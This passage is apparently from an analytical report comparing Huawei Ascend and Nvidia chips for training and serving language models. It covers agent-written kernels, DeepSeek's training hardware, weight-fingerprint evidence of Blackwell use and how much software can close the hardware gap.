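MiniCPM5 1B is the most informative case because it was run on both chips. The Ascend's utilization was 83 percent of the H100's with the existing frameworks and 91 percent with ForgeTrain's. Agents closed about half of the gap in utilization, though the H100 also has higher peak throughput. In a longer run on 32 Ascend chips, with an older agent, the gain over MindSpeed was smaller, with utilization of 37.0 percent against MindSpeed's 33.6. The final loss was almost identical to MindSpeed's, but average test scores were 0.7 points lower, with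 drops of more than 4 points on two of the eight tests and gains on four.

The work was also quick, with one H100 framework overtaking Megatron-LM after about ten hours and reaching its final speed two to three days later. But the largest model had 16 billion parameters, and the largest on Ascend had one billion. A one-billion-parameter model fits on a single chip, so the Ascend tests didn't require splitting a model across many chips. He and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet shown the method works for larger models.

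### CAKE

*CAKE* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers only Nvidia chips. The team, from Nvidia and Carnegie Mellon University, argues that ordinary tools give agents too little information. When a kernel freezes, agents can't tell which group of threads failed to signal another, and they can't work out why a kernel is slow from a single timing. CAKE has agents write in a special language that names the job of each group of threads and every handover between them. The compiler can then identify a faulty handover before the kernel runs and estimate which part will be slowest. When a kind of failure recurs, agents add a check for it to the compiler.

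In the main test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol wrote a clustering kernel for the B200 without seeing any existing low-level code for it. Over three runs, the median result with CAKE was 1.14 times as fast as a tuned Triton kernel. When the same model wrote CUDA and PTX directly, the median was 0.93 times as fast. The ranges overlapped, since the best direct run reached 1.15, and three runs are too few to estimate the difference precisely.

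The table gives other results on the B200. FlashInfer is a widely used library of kernels for running language models.

| Kernel | Baseline | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi Delta Attention, reading prompts | official FlashKDA code | 2.05 |
| Kimi Delta Attention, generating text | FlashInfer | 1.14 |
| Small matrix multiplications | FlashInfer | 1.22 to 1.30 |
| Expert layer, time on the GPU | FlashInfer | 1.17 and 1.22 |
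| Expert layer, time for the whole call | FlashInfer | 4.0 and 6.2 |

FlashInfer is a strong baseline, and most of the gains over it are moderate. The 2.05x speedup over the official FlashKDA code suggests that this code ran well short of the B200's limit.

The expert layer is the closest of these to a port, because the agents started with a kernel that other developers had written for Hopper and rewrote it for Blackwell. The new kernel was up to 6.2 times as fast over the whole call, but only about 1.2 times as fast in GPU time. Most of the difference came from launching two operations instead of five and handling temporary memory more simply.

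### Who gains if porting becomes cheap

Part of Nvidia's lead comes from its large stock of fast, tested kernels, and agents make such a stock cheaper to build. ForgeTrain's results suggest that agents help most where the existing software is weak, which would favor Huawei. The most common operations on Nvidia chips also have little room left for improvement. ForgeTrain's matrix multiplication kernels reached 62 to 83 percent of the H100's peak, compared with 66 to 82 percent for those in Nvidia's library.

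New operations are different, because nobody has tuned them yet. Agents doubled the speed of Kimi Delta Attention on the B200, which benefits owners of Blackwell chips. If agents speed up new kernels equally on all chips, Nvidia's relative lead on those kernels stays the same.

Agents may also write better code for Nvidia's chips than for Ascend, because language models have learned from a lot of public CUDA code, while Ascend code is scarce. *SLAI T-Rex* reports that fixed collections of optimization tips can narrow an agent's search too much on Ascend, so they don't fully make up for this shortage. DeepSeek's published libraries should help by giving agents good Ascend code to start from.

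Developers under export controls may also lack access to the strongest agents. CAKE used an OpenAI model, and versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote all of ForgeTrain's H100 frameworks. Such limits don't block all access, since most of the ForgeTrain team works in Beijing. Chinese models can also do some of this work. GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, wrote a framework for the 130-million-parameter model on Ascend that reached 24.9 percent utilization, compared with 23.0 for PyTorch, a gain of 8 percent over a weak baseline. None of these studies gave the same Ascend task to a Chinese and an American model, so it is unknown how much worse the weaker agent would do.

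Porting a kernel can't raise a chip's peak speed or add circuits the chip lacks. The 910C has no circuits for FP8 multiplication, so however well an agent rewrites DeepGEMM's FP8 kernels for it, they will have to multiply in 8-bit integers or 16-bit numbers.

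## Training and serving on Huawei Ascend systems

Huawei compensates for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix384 system joins 384 Ascend 910C processors. This makes up for much of the difference in speed between the 910C and Nvidia's chips, but it uses far more power and needs far more memory chips.

### CloudMatrix384

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* describes a system of 48 servers, each with eight 910Cs and four Huawei CPUs. The servers fill 12 racks, and four more hold only switches. One fast network, the Unified Bus, connects every chip to every other, even across racks. Huawei reports that bandwidth between servers is less than 3 percent lower than within a server, and that going between servers adds less than a microsecond of delay.

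The table compares the whole system with Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack. Each system's figures are those of a single chip multiplied by the number of chips, with the B200 as the chip for Nvidia.

| | CloudMatrix384 | 72-chip Nvidia rack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit operations per second (quadrillions) | 307 | 162 | 1.9 |
| 8-bit operations per second (quadrillions) | about 576 | 324 | 1.8 |
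| FP4 operations per second (quadrillions) | none | 648 | – |
| Memory (TB) | 49 | up to 14 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 |
| Scale-up link bandwidth (TB/s) | 301 | 130 | 2.3 |

Each 910C does about a third as many 16-bit operations per second as a B200, but Huawei's system has more than five times as many chips as the Nvidia rack. Huawei's 8-bit figure is for integer operations, while Nvidia's is for FP8. A developer who can use FP4 for most of the work would still get more operations per second from the Nvidia rack.

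CloudMatrix384 uses 2.6 times as much power per operation as Nvidia's rack, according to Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. Because it can also do nearly twice as many operations per second, it would draw four to five times as much power in total. Part of the extra power goes to the links between chips. Copper cables can't carry data fast enough across the system's 16 racks, so Huawei uses only optical cables, with 14 transceivers per chip, or about 5,400 in all. Patel, Nishball and Xie point out that China has plenty of electricity.

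Memory chips were harder to get. Each 910C has eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so one CloudMatrix384 needs 3,072. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) report in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that by September 2025 China had obtained about 13 million stacks, mostly from Samsung, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. They expected the Chinese manufacturer CXMT to make only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, or roughly 650 to 780 CloudMatrix384 systems. The supply of memory therefore limits how far Huawei can make up for slower chips by using more of them.

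### Running DeepSeek-R1

Huawei tested the system with DeepSeek-R1, using separate groups of chips to process prompts and to generate text. A generating group has 160 chips with two dies each, and Huawei put one expert on each of the 320 dies. These are the 256 experts that the router chooses from, 32 copies of the one that every token uses, and 32 spare copies to even out the load. DeepSeek's own generating groups had 144 H800s, with three experts on each H800.

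When hundreds of dies exchange small messages, the fixed delay of starting each transfer matters more than bandwidth. The 910C normally uses a separate copying engine that is slow to start. Huawei instead had the vector cores write directly into the other chips' memory. It also rounded each token's data to 8-bit integers before sending it, which reduced a message from 14 to 7.5 kilobytes. Each die reserved 645 megabytes for the largest possible number of arriving tokens, so that no chip had to stop and allocate memory.

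The table compares Huawei's results with DeepSeek's figures for its own service.

| | Ascend 910C | H800 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens per second per chip | 5,655 | 4,026 |
| Output tokens per second per chip | 1,943 | 1,850 |
| 8-bit peak (trillion operations per second) | about 1,500 | 1,979 |
| Output tokens per second per trillion operations | 1.29 | 0.93 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.2 | 3.35 |

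Huawei's headline figure for prompts is higher, at 6,688 tokens per second, but it holds only if the work divides perfectly evenly among the experts. DeepSeek's figure excludes the 56.3 percent of prompt tokens whose results DeepSeek had already stored from earlier requests. Including those tokens, each H800 handled 9,213 per second.

Huawei emphasizes output per unit of peak arithmetic, where the 910C is 38 percent ahead of the H800. That comparison favors the 910C for two reasons. First, DeepSeek's figures are averages from a live service with requests of every length, while Huawei ran a test with about 4,000 tokens of earlier text per request. Against DeepSeek's controlled test, which produced 2,325 tokens per second, the 910C's lead is only about 10 percent. Second, generating text depends heavily on memory bandwidth, which is almost the same on the two chips. For each terabyte per second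 of bandwidth, the 910C produced about 610 tokens per second, while the H800 produced 550 in live service and 690 in the controlled test. The two chips are therefore about equally efficient at generating text, before counting power.

Output also depends on how quickly each user must receive tokens. When Huawei lowered the limit from 50 to 15 milliseconds per token, output fell from 1,943 to 538 tokens per second per chip.

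### Post-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro

Training is harder because the chips also have to store and exchange corrections to the weights. On June 5, 2026, a group that included Huawei and the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute announced that it had post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Ascend 910Cs. The cluster had at least 1,000 Huawei chips, according to a Shenzhen government post that Feng (2026) cites in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*. That would equal nearly three CloudMatrix384 systems. The group updated all 1.6 trillion parameters and published the technical details in July in *SLAI T-Rex*.

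Memory was the first constraint. The optimizer keeps three 32-bit numbers for each parameter, which take up about 19 terabytes for this model. The weights used in computation, the gradients and the intermediate results take up more. Each of the 910C's two dies has only 64 gigabytes, so the team began with tensor parallelism over four dies to make everything fit.

#### Where the time went

Communication took 52.2 percent of the time that the devices spent running kernels. The table shows what caused it.

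| Method of splitting the work | Seconds | Share of all kernel time |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor and data parallelism | 19.71 | 25.2% |
| Pipeline parallelism | 14.95 | 19.2% |
| Expert parallelism | 5.91 | 7.6% |
| Other | 0.18 | 0.2% |

When DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, exchanging tokens between experts took about as long as the computation. Here it took relatively little time, which the team attributes to the system's fast links. The pipeline figure includes time spent waiting as well as sending, because a chip ready to receive data has to wait if the previous stage is late.

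The sparse attention computation was also inefficient. Its kernels took about a quarter of the computing time, more than the main kernels for ordinary and expert matrix multiplication combined. The expert multiplications kept the cube cores busy more than 95 percent of the time, but in the largest attention kernel, which handles the backward pass, the arithmetic units were active only about 9.5 percent of the time. The selected tokens are scattered through memory, so the kernel spent most of its time finding and moving their data.

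One training step also launched 206,503 kernels, 58 percent of which finished in under 20 microseconds. These short kernels took only 2.2 percent of the computing time, but each one has to be scheduled, and each may write a result to main memory that the next one reads back. Converting numbers between formats took 40,063 launches and 6 percent of the computing time.

#### How the team raised utilization

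The team first changed how it split the model, reducing tensor parallelism in the attention layers from four dies to two and no longer dividing individual experts. It also gave each device several small groups of layers from different parts of the model, instead of one large group. Each device can then start on its first group sooner, so it spends less time idle while the pipeline fills.

The team decided against DeepSeek's DualPipe schedule, which hides the exchange of data between experts, because that exchange took up only 14.5 percent of the communication time on this system. DualPipe also needs a second set of layers, and there was no room for it because memory use had already reached 52 to 55 of the 64 gigabytes.

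Other changes improved the coordination between the Ascend chips and the servers' ordinary processors. The software moved the optimizer's data to the servers' main memory and brought it back in pieces. While a chip updated one piece, the software fetched the next and returned the previous one, so most of the copying took no extra time. Before each expert exchange, the devices also have to wait for a count of the tokens each expert will receive. During that wait, the chips now compute the expert that every token uses, which doesn't depend on the count.

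Finally, the team used its AuraKernel agent to speed up the largest kernels and merged many small ones so that intermediate results stay in on-chip memory.

Together, the changes raised MFU from 11.67 to 34.22 percent. Based on the 910C's 16-bit peak, that is an increase from about 93 to 274 trillion useful operations per second per chip. DeepSeek got about 386 trillion from each H800 when it trained V3. The 910C therefore did roughly 70 percent as much useful work per second as the H800, and its peak is 81 percent of the H800's, although the models and the kind of training differed.

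The 2.93-fold gain is relative to an open-source recipe that used less than an eighth of the chip's arithmetic capacity. A developer who started with better software would gain less. The final utilization of 34 percent is more informative because it is close to what good teams get with large MoE models on Nvidia's chips.

The training appears to have worked correctly. V4-Pro's average score on operations research problems, such as scheduling and allocating resources, rose from 70.16 to 77.33 percent. But this was a much smaller job than pre-training. The team fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 examples and also trained it further on specialist texts. At 274 trillion operations per second, each chip could train a model with 49 billion active parameters on about 930 tokens per second, ignoring the computation for attention. A thousand chips would need about six months to process the 14.8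 trillion tokens DeepSeek used for V3. Over that time, hardware failures and small numerical errors would have many more chances to ruin the run.

### Pre-training on Ascend

Huawei has pre-trained large models on its own chips. In 2025 it reported training Pangu Ultra, a 135-billion-parameter model, on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 Ascend processors. It then trained Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion parameters and a design similar to DeepSeek-V3's, on about 6,000 Ascend processors. The table lists these runs alongside the V4-Pro work and the largest Ascend run in *ForgeTrain*.

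| Model | Stage | Parameters | Active per token | Ascend chips | MFU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra, 2025 | pre-training | 135 billion | all | 8,192 | over 50 |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, 2025 | pre-training | 718 billion | 39 billion | about 6,000 | 30.0 |
| MiniCPM5 1B, 2026 | pre-training | 1 billion | all | 32 | 37.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 2026 | post-training | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | at least 1,000 | 34.2 |

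The drop in MFU from over 50 percent to 30 percent between the two Pangu models probably has more to do with MoE than with Ascend. *ForgeTrain* reports a similar drop on H100s running the same Nvidia software, from 48.7 percent for an ordinary model to 23.5 percent for an MoE model. But a given MFU means fewer useful operations per second on a chip with a lower peak. At 40 percent, a 910C does 320 trillion per second and an H100 does nearly 400 trillion.

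The Pangu results show that Huawei's own engineers can complete a long pre-training run on Ascend chips. There is less evidence that other companies can. Z.ai said in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image, a 16-billion-parameter image generator, on Ascend servers, but that model is about a fiftieth the size of Pangu Ultra MoE.

DeepSeek apparently tried a larger training run on Ascend chips and failed. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people, that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend chips after it released R1 that January. According to the report, DeepSeek ran into repeated technical problems while training its next model and couldn't complete a successful run, even after Huawei sent engineers to its offices. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training but kept working with Ascend chips for running the model. The newspaper's sources blamed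 unstable operation, slower links between chips and software that was worse than Nvidia's. In September 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues also wrote that using Huawei chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model.

The complaint about software is credible, since an open-source recipe for V4-Pro still reached only 11.67 percent utilization in 2026. The complaint about links would fit a cluster of ordinary Ascend servers better than CloudMatrix384. Huawei had trained a model of about V3's size on Ascend by then, so neither complaint shows that the chips were incapable of the job. More likely, an outside laboratory with its own model design could not get the system to run reliably in the time it had.

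### The Ascend 950

Huawei intends the 950PR, which has cheaper memory, for processing prompts, and the 950DT, which has faster memory, for training and generating text. Huawei designed the memory in both. Both chips have announced peaks of 1,000 trillion operations per second in FP8 and 2,000 trillion in FP4, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*.

The products have fallen somewhat short of the plan. The Atlas 350, a card built around the 950PR, does 1,560 trillion FP4 operations per second and has up to 112 gigabytes of memory instead of the planned 128, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*. The 950DT's published speeds, 804 trillion operations per second in FP8 and 1,560 trillion in FP4, are also about a fifth below plan.

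Huawei sells both chips in many variants because only a fraction of the dies and memory stacks meet the full specification, as Shan and Patel explain. The rest have defects, are too slow or use too much power. Nvidia also sells chips with some cores disabled, but Huawei grades the memory as well and combines weaker memory with weaker processors. Some variants may exist only for testing or in simulation.

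Their measurements of one 950PR in October 2026 covered delays more than computing speed. Memory reads took about a third longer with all 56 vector cores active than with 18 or fewer. Timing differences also showed that the cores are split across two dies, and that each cube core shares some resources with two vector cores. These details help kernel developers. The chip drew 203 watts when idle.

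#### DeepSeek's figures for the 950DT

On December 1, DeepSeek released its DeepInfer code along with figures from its own service, which are much better evidence of the chip's speed. 凤凰网 reports in *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) that for V4.1-Flash on 950DTs, with prompts averaging 98,440 tokens, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each user then got 137.9 tokens per second.

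The wait was short because DeepSeek reused stored results. Users of coding agents and long chats repeatedly send much of the same text, so DeepSeek had already processed 97.2 percent of the prompt tokens in earlier requests. Each chip processed 26,030 new prompt tokens per second, or 929,600 if stored tokens are included. The higher figure reflects how much text users repeat more than how fast the chip is.

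DeepSeek also published charts that compare the 950DT with Nvidia's B200, using the same model and settings. The values in the table are approximate because a contributor to 钛媒体 read them off the charts for *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*. The table gives output tokens per second per chip, with the experts spread over 64 chips and about 130,000 tokens of earlier text per user. The speeds per user are the outputs divided by the number of users.

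| Users per chip | 950DT | B200 | 950DT as share of B200 (%) | Speed per user, 950DT | Speed per user, B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93 | 338 | 363 |
| 16 | 4,700 | 5,600 | 84 | 294 | 350 |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65 | 213 | 328 |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47 | 131 | 280 |
| 128 | 9,150 | 23,800 | 38 | 71 | 186 |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36 | 39 | 108 |

With only a few users, neither chip is fully used, so the B200's higher peak performance makes little difference. The B200's advantage grows with the number of users. 钛媒体 attributes this to memory, but the 950DT has about half the B200's memory bandwidth and eventually produces only 36 percent of its output. The B200's FP8 arithmetic, which is 5.6 times as fast, is probably also contributing at that point.

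DeepSeek's live speed of 138 tokens per second corresponds to about 60 users per 950DT. With the same number of users, the 950DT produces nearly half as many tokens as a B200, but this comparison understates the B200's advantage because its users get their answers twice as fast. The table's values imply that at 131 tokens per second for each user, a B200 could serve about 200 users and produce roughly 26,500 tokens per second in total. The 950DT produces 8,400 at that speed, or about a third as much.

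Other figures from DeepSeek agree with that estimate. The 950DT processed prompts at about 37 percent of the B200's speed at every batch size on the charts. DeepSeek also calculated that each 950DT earns about 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices, according to 财新网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾平台生产级推理代码 每卡每小时收入118元* (2026). 金融界's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码* (2026) gives a figure of 318 yuan for a competing product, so the 950DT earns 37 percent as much.

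The 950DT's performance, a third of a B200's, is still about twice what its FP8 peak would suggest. Other companies may not do as well with the published code. 科技日报 reports in *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026) that the code omits the system that stores and shares earlier results across machines and the one that balances load between copies of the model. Without an equivalent store, a chip would have to process all 98,440 tokens of an average prompt. At 26,030 tokens per second, that would take almost four seconds, compared with about a tenth of a second when results for 97.2 percent of the tokens are already stored.

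## Which chips Chinese developers have used

A strong model shows that good programming made up for poor chips only if its developer trained it on poor chips. Some Chinese developers have named their training chips, but others have not, including DeepSeek for V4. The evidence suggests that several of the newest models were trained on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips.

### Models whose developers named the chips

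DeepSeek disclosed that it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell in China until October 2023. The H800's only weakness is its slow connections to other chips.

Tencent used a much slower chip for Hunyuan-Large, an MoE model released in November 2024. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) reports that Tencent's notes on the code name the H20 as the training chip. It also cites three features of the code: a communication library that works only on Nvidia chips, the BF16 format, which Nvidia has supported since Ampere, and a type of direct transfer between chips that Nvidia allows only on its data-center products. These features are equally consistent with an A100 or H100, so the identification depends on Tencent's own statement.

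Tencent probably made up for slow chips mainly by using a lot of them. At equal utilization, a developer needs nearly seven H20s to do the arithmetic of one H800. Gupta and colleagues conclude that better software has overcome the limits on hardware, but the methods they list, such as BF16 and dividing the training data structures among chips, are standard and would help an H100 just as much. They also put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, although its 16-bit peak is only 15 percent of the H100's.

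Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, reported in March 2025 that it had trained a 300-billion-parameter Ling model without premium GPUs, and that the cheaper chips cut its computing costs by about 20 percent. Reports of training on Huawei's chips are rarer. In May 2026, Hugging Face, which runs the main website for downloadable models, surveyed the training hardware of the site's 4,000 most popular models. It found only one notable developer, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), that had documented training on Huawei's Ascend chips.

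Meituan, a food-delivery company, has described a far larger run on Chinese chips. It stated in June 2026 that it had trained LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimate the computation from the model's 48 billion active parameters and 35 trillion training tokens:

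6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

By the same formula, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needed slightly less, about 9.7 × 10²⁴.

Meituan did not name the chip but said that it had less memory than an H800. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham infer that it was probably Huawei's older 910B, which has 64 gigabytes, and rule out the 910C, which has 128. But the 910C may also fit, because software treats it as two devices with 64 gigabytes each, and Meituan's groups of up to 48 servers are the same size as a CloudMatrix384, which Huawei builds from 910Cs.

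Meituan says the training run finished without returning to an earlier checkpoint. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that it took about 1.7 million chip-days, and that H800s would have needed about 300,000 at the speed DeepSeek reached with V3. Their estimate depends on assumed values for utilization and lost time, because Meituan has not published the actual figures. LongCat performs about as well as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but not as well as the leading models.

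### What DeepSeek has disclosed about V4

DeepSeek does not name its pre-training chips in *DeepSeek-V4*. It mentions Nvidia and Ascend chips only as the platforms on which it tested its method for overlapping communication with computation.

DeepSeek evidently wrote its training software for Nvidia chips, though it may also have had a version for Huawei's Ascend chips. To make training runs exactly repeatable, DeepSeek gave each "SM", Nvidia's abbreviation for a processor block, its own buffer for partial sums during the backward pass of attention, which happens only in training. DeepSeek also refers to its existing FP8 training framework, and Huawei had no chip with FP8 circuits until the Ascend 950 in 2026.

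Press accounts of V4's release in April 2026 conflict over which chips DeepSeek used to train it. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend processors. Tom's Hardware wrote that training on Ascend had let DeepSeek avoid Nvidia's supply chain entirely. According to Quartz (2026), Huawei acknowledged that its chips had played a role, but how the work was divided between Huawei and Nvidia chips was unknown. Liu Zhiyuan, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, thought that Nvidia chips had probably done most of it.

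Huawei announced that Ascend 950 systems would support DeepSeek's V4, but it did not specify a stage of training, and "support" could mean only running the finished model. Hugging Face found no mention of training on Ascend chips in DeepSeek's technical reports or in the descriptions published with its models.

DeepSeek seems to have tried training on Huawei's Ascend chips. The Chinese news outlet 36Kr, translated in the ChinaTalk newsletter's *DeepSeek V4*, reported that V4 was delayed partly because DeepSeek was moving its training software from Nvidia to Ascend, and that the company had a serious training failure in mid-2025. This fits the Financial Times' account of a failed run on Ascend chips. DeepSeek may then have returned to Nvidia for pre-training and used Ascend for some of the post-training, which suits those chips better.

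### Traces of Blackwell in the published weights

The best technical evidence comes from Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, an analysis Will DePue published in November 2026. Before training, a developer fills the model's weight matrices with random numbers, which the software generates from a starting value called a seed. A chip produces these numbers in parallel, and in common software the number of processor blocks affects where each number goes in a matrix. An H800 has 132 blocks, a B200 or B300 has 148, and a GB200 or GB300 has 152. The same seed can therefore produce different matrices on different chips.

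Training changes the weights but leaves a faint trace of their starting values. Unemployment Labs searched about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and layouts for ones that reproduce this trace.

A faint trace is enough because the matrices are so large. For example, one expert matrix in V4-Pro has 7,168 × 3,072 weights, or about 22 million. Two unrelated sets of 22 million random numbers typically have a correlation of about

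1 / √22,000,000 ≈ 0.0002

If the finished weights still had a correlation of 0.01 with the right starting values, the match would be 47 times as strong as a typical chance result, or 47 sigma. The best chance match in 6 trillion attempts should reach about 8 sigma. The strongest matches for the six models that pointed to Blackwell ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma.

The table shows when each developer's models switched from Hopper to Blackwell. It leaves out the sixth model, Kimi K3.1-Pro, which starts from the same seed as K3. The last column gives the estimated number of Blackwell chips used in each training run.

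| Developer | Latest model listed as Hopper | Model matching Blackwell | Matching chips | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash (April 2026) | B200 or B300 | 1,000–1,500 |
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Pro (April 2026) | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–2,500 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–3,000 |
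| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026) | B200 or B300 | 500–600 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) | GB200 or GB300 | 1,100–1,650 |

The newest readable models from Alibaba, Tencent, Z.ai, Xiaomi and StepFun still matched Hopper. LongCat-2.0 had no Nvidia fingerprint, which agrees with Meituan's account. The method correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had named it. A Hopper match can't distinguish between the H800, the server version of the H100 and the H200, which all have the same fingerprint. Moonshot itself disclosed that it used H800s for Kimi K2 and K2.5.

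A Blackwell match is evidence only about which chips a developer used to create the starting weights. The developer could have trained the model on other chips, although there is no obvious reason to do so. Specially configured AMD chips could also produce the same pattern, but Unemployment Labs ruled that out for V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the other five models. The fingerprints and the wording of DeepSeek's own report together make it likely that DeepSeek did most of V4's pre-training on Nvidia chips, probably Blackwells. The fingerprints do not show where the chips were or how DeepSeek got access to them.

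### Smuggled and rented chips

In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on Blackwell chips smuggled into China through other countries, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). The report relied on six unnamed sources and put the number of chips at "several thousand". Nvidia called such reports far-fetched, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*.

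In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably at a data center in Inner Mongolia. The official did not explain how the government knew. Arab News reported that Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond. The official also predicted that DeepSeek would claim to have used Huawei's chips, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*. The fingerprints later supported the claim about the type of chip, but they are not evidence of smuggling.

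Estimates of total chip smuggling are very uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

Chinese companies can also use Blackwells outside China. Unemployment Labs cites a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 of them, worth more than $2.5 billion, were being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance. That is at least 12 times the best estimate for any run in the table, so one such data center could train several of these models at once. US officials feared that Chinese companies had bought Blackwells through foreign subsidiaries, and new guidance in June 2026 aimed to close that loophole (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*). The H200s that the United States has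 licensed cannot explain the fingerprints, because they are Hopper chips.

### DeepSeek's supply of Huawei chips

According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July 2026 that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he described as equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek had paused its next round of fundraising and that Liang was frustrated that the discussion had become public, which suggests that the transcript is at least partly genuine.

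A ratio of four Ascend chips to one Blackwell is reasonable for running models. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate three to five, and by DeepSeek's later figures the Ascend 950DT is equivalent to about a third of a B200. For training, Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that one Nvidia GB300 does as much as eight to ten Ascends, because training needs more arithmetic and loses more time to communication and failures. At that ratio, 16,000 Huawei chips would equal 1,600 to 2,000 Blackwells, somewhat fewer than the estimate for V4-Pro's run. They conclude that the Huawei chips could plausibly serve DeepSeek's current users and do much of its post-training, but that this does not show V4 was pre-trained on them.

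DeepSeek has reportedly ordered another 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for running models, ten times its reported allocation. According to two people cited in The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, Liang told investors that using more Chinese chips for training was a major priority and that Huawei might start delivering training chips in the fourth quarter of 2026. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to use the Ascend 950 as the main training chip for its next model, V5, in 2027. If these reports are right, DeepSeek has yet to do full training on Huawei chips, which is another reason to doubt that it pre-trained V4 on them.

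### How much credit programming deserves

DeepSeek-V3 is good evidence that careful programming can make up for slow links between chips, because DeepSeek named the chips and explained the workarounds. V4 and Kimi K3 are poor evidence that developers can do without the newest chips, since DeepSeek and Moonshot probably had them. LongCat is some evidence that Chinese chips can pre-train a model of V4's size, though they apparently need several times as many chip-days as H800s would.

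Even if DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on Blackwells, it may not have needed them. A cluster of 2,250 Blackwells running at 35 percent of the B200's 16-bit peak could do the pre-training in about 63 days, while the 2,048 H800s that trained V3 would take about 142 days at the speed they ran then. Blackwell would have saved DeepSeek a few months, or the cost of a larger Hopper cluster.

Training on the outputs of American models may also account for part of these models' quality. US officials accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this.

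Ant Group's choice of chips suggests that the newest hardware is still worth having. In 2025 the company argued that a developer could train a large model well on cheaper chips, but by October 2026 it had apparently moved its Ling models to Blackwell.

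## How much of the hardware gap software can close

A developer's useful computing is the product of three factors:

useful computing = number of chips × peak rate in the best usable format × utilization

Export controls limit the number of chips and their peak rate. Software mainly raises utilization, though it can also make a narrower number format usable.

### The same number of chips

The table compares a single Ascend 910C, H800 and B200 in training. The 910C's utilization comes from the post-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the H800's FP8 figure comes from DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek did not train the full V3 in BF16, so the 35 percent utilization for both Nvidia chips in that format is an assumption. The B200's FP4 figure adds the 20 percent speedup over BF16 that *Dory1.0-4B* reported for a small model.

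| Chip | Format | Peak (trillion/s) | Utilization (%) | Useful work (trillion/s) | Relative to the 910C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | BF16 | 800 | 34.2 | 274 | 1.0 |
| H800 | BF16 | 989 | 35 (assumed) | 346 | 1.3 |
| B200 | BF16 | 2,250 | 35 (assumed) | 788 | 2.9 |
| H800 | FP8 | 1,979 | 19.5 | 386 | 1.4 |
| B200 | FP4 | 9,000 | 10.5 (assumed) | 945 | 3.5 |

BF16 is also the 910C's best proven format for large training runs. If each chip ran in its best format, a developer would need about 3,450 910Cs or 2,450 H800s to match 1,000 B200s.

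The B200's peak throughput in FP4 is 11 times the 910C's in BF16, but the B200 does only 3.5 times as much useful work because much of a training step gains nothing from FP4. Better software can widen this gap as well as narrow it. If it raised the B200 to 19.5 percent of its FP4 peak, the share the H800 reaches in FP8, the B200 would do 1,755 trillion useful operations per second, 6.4 times as many as the 910C.

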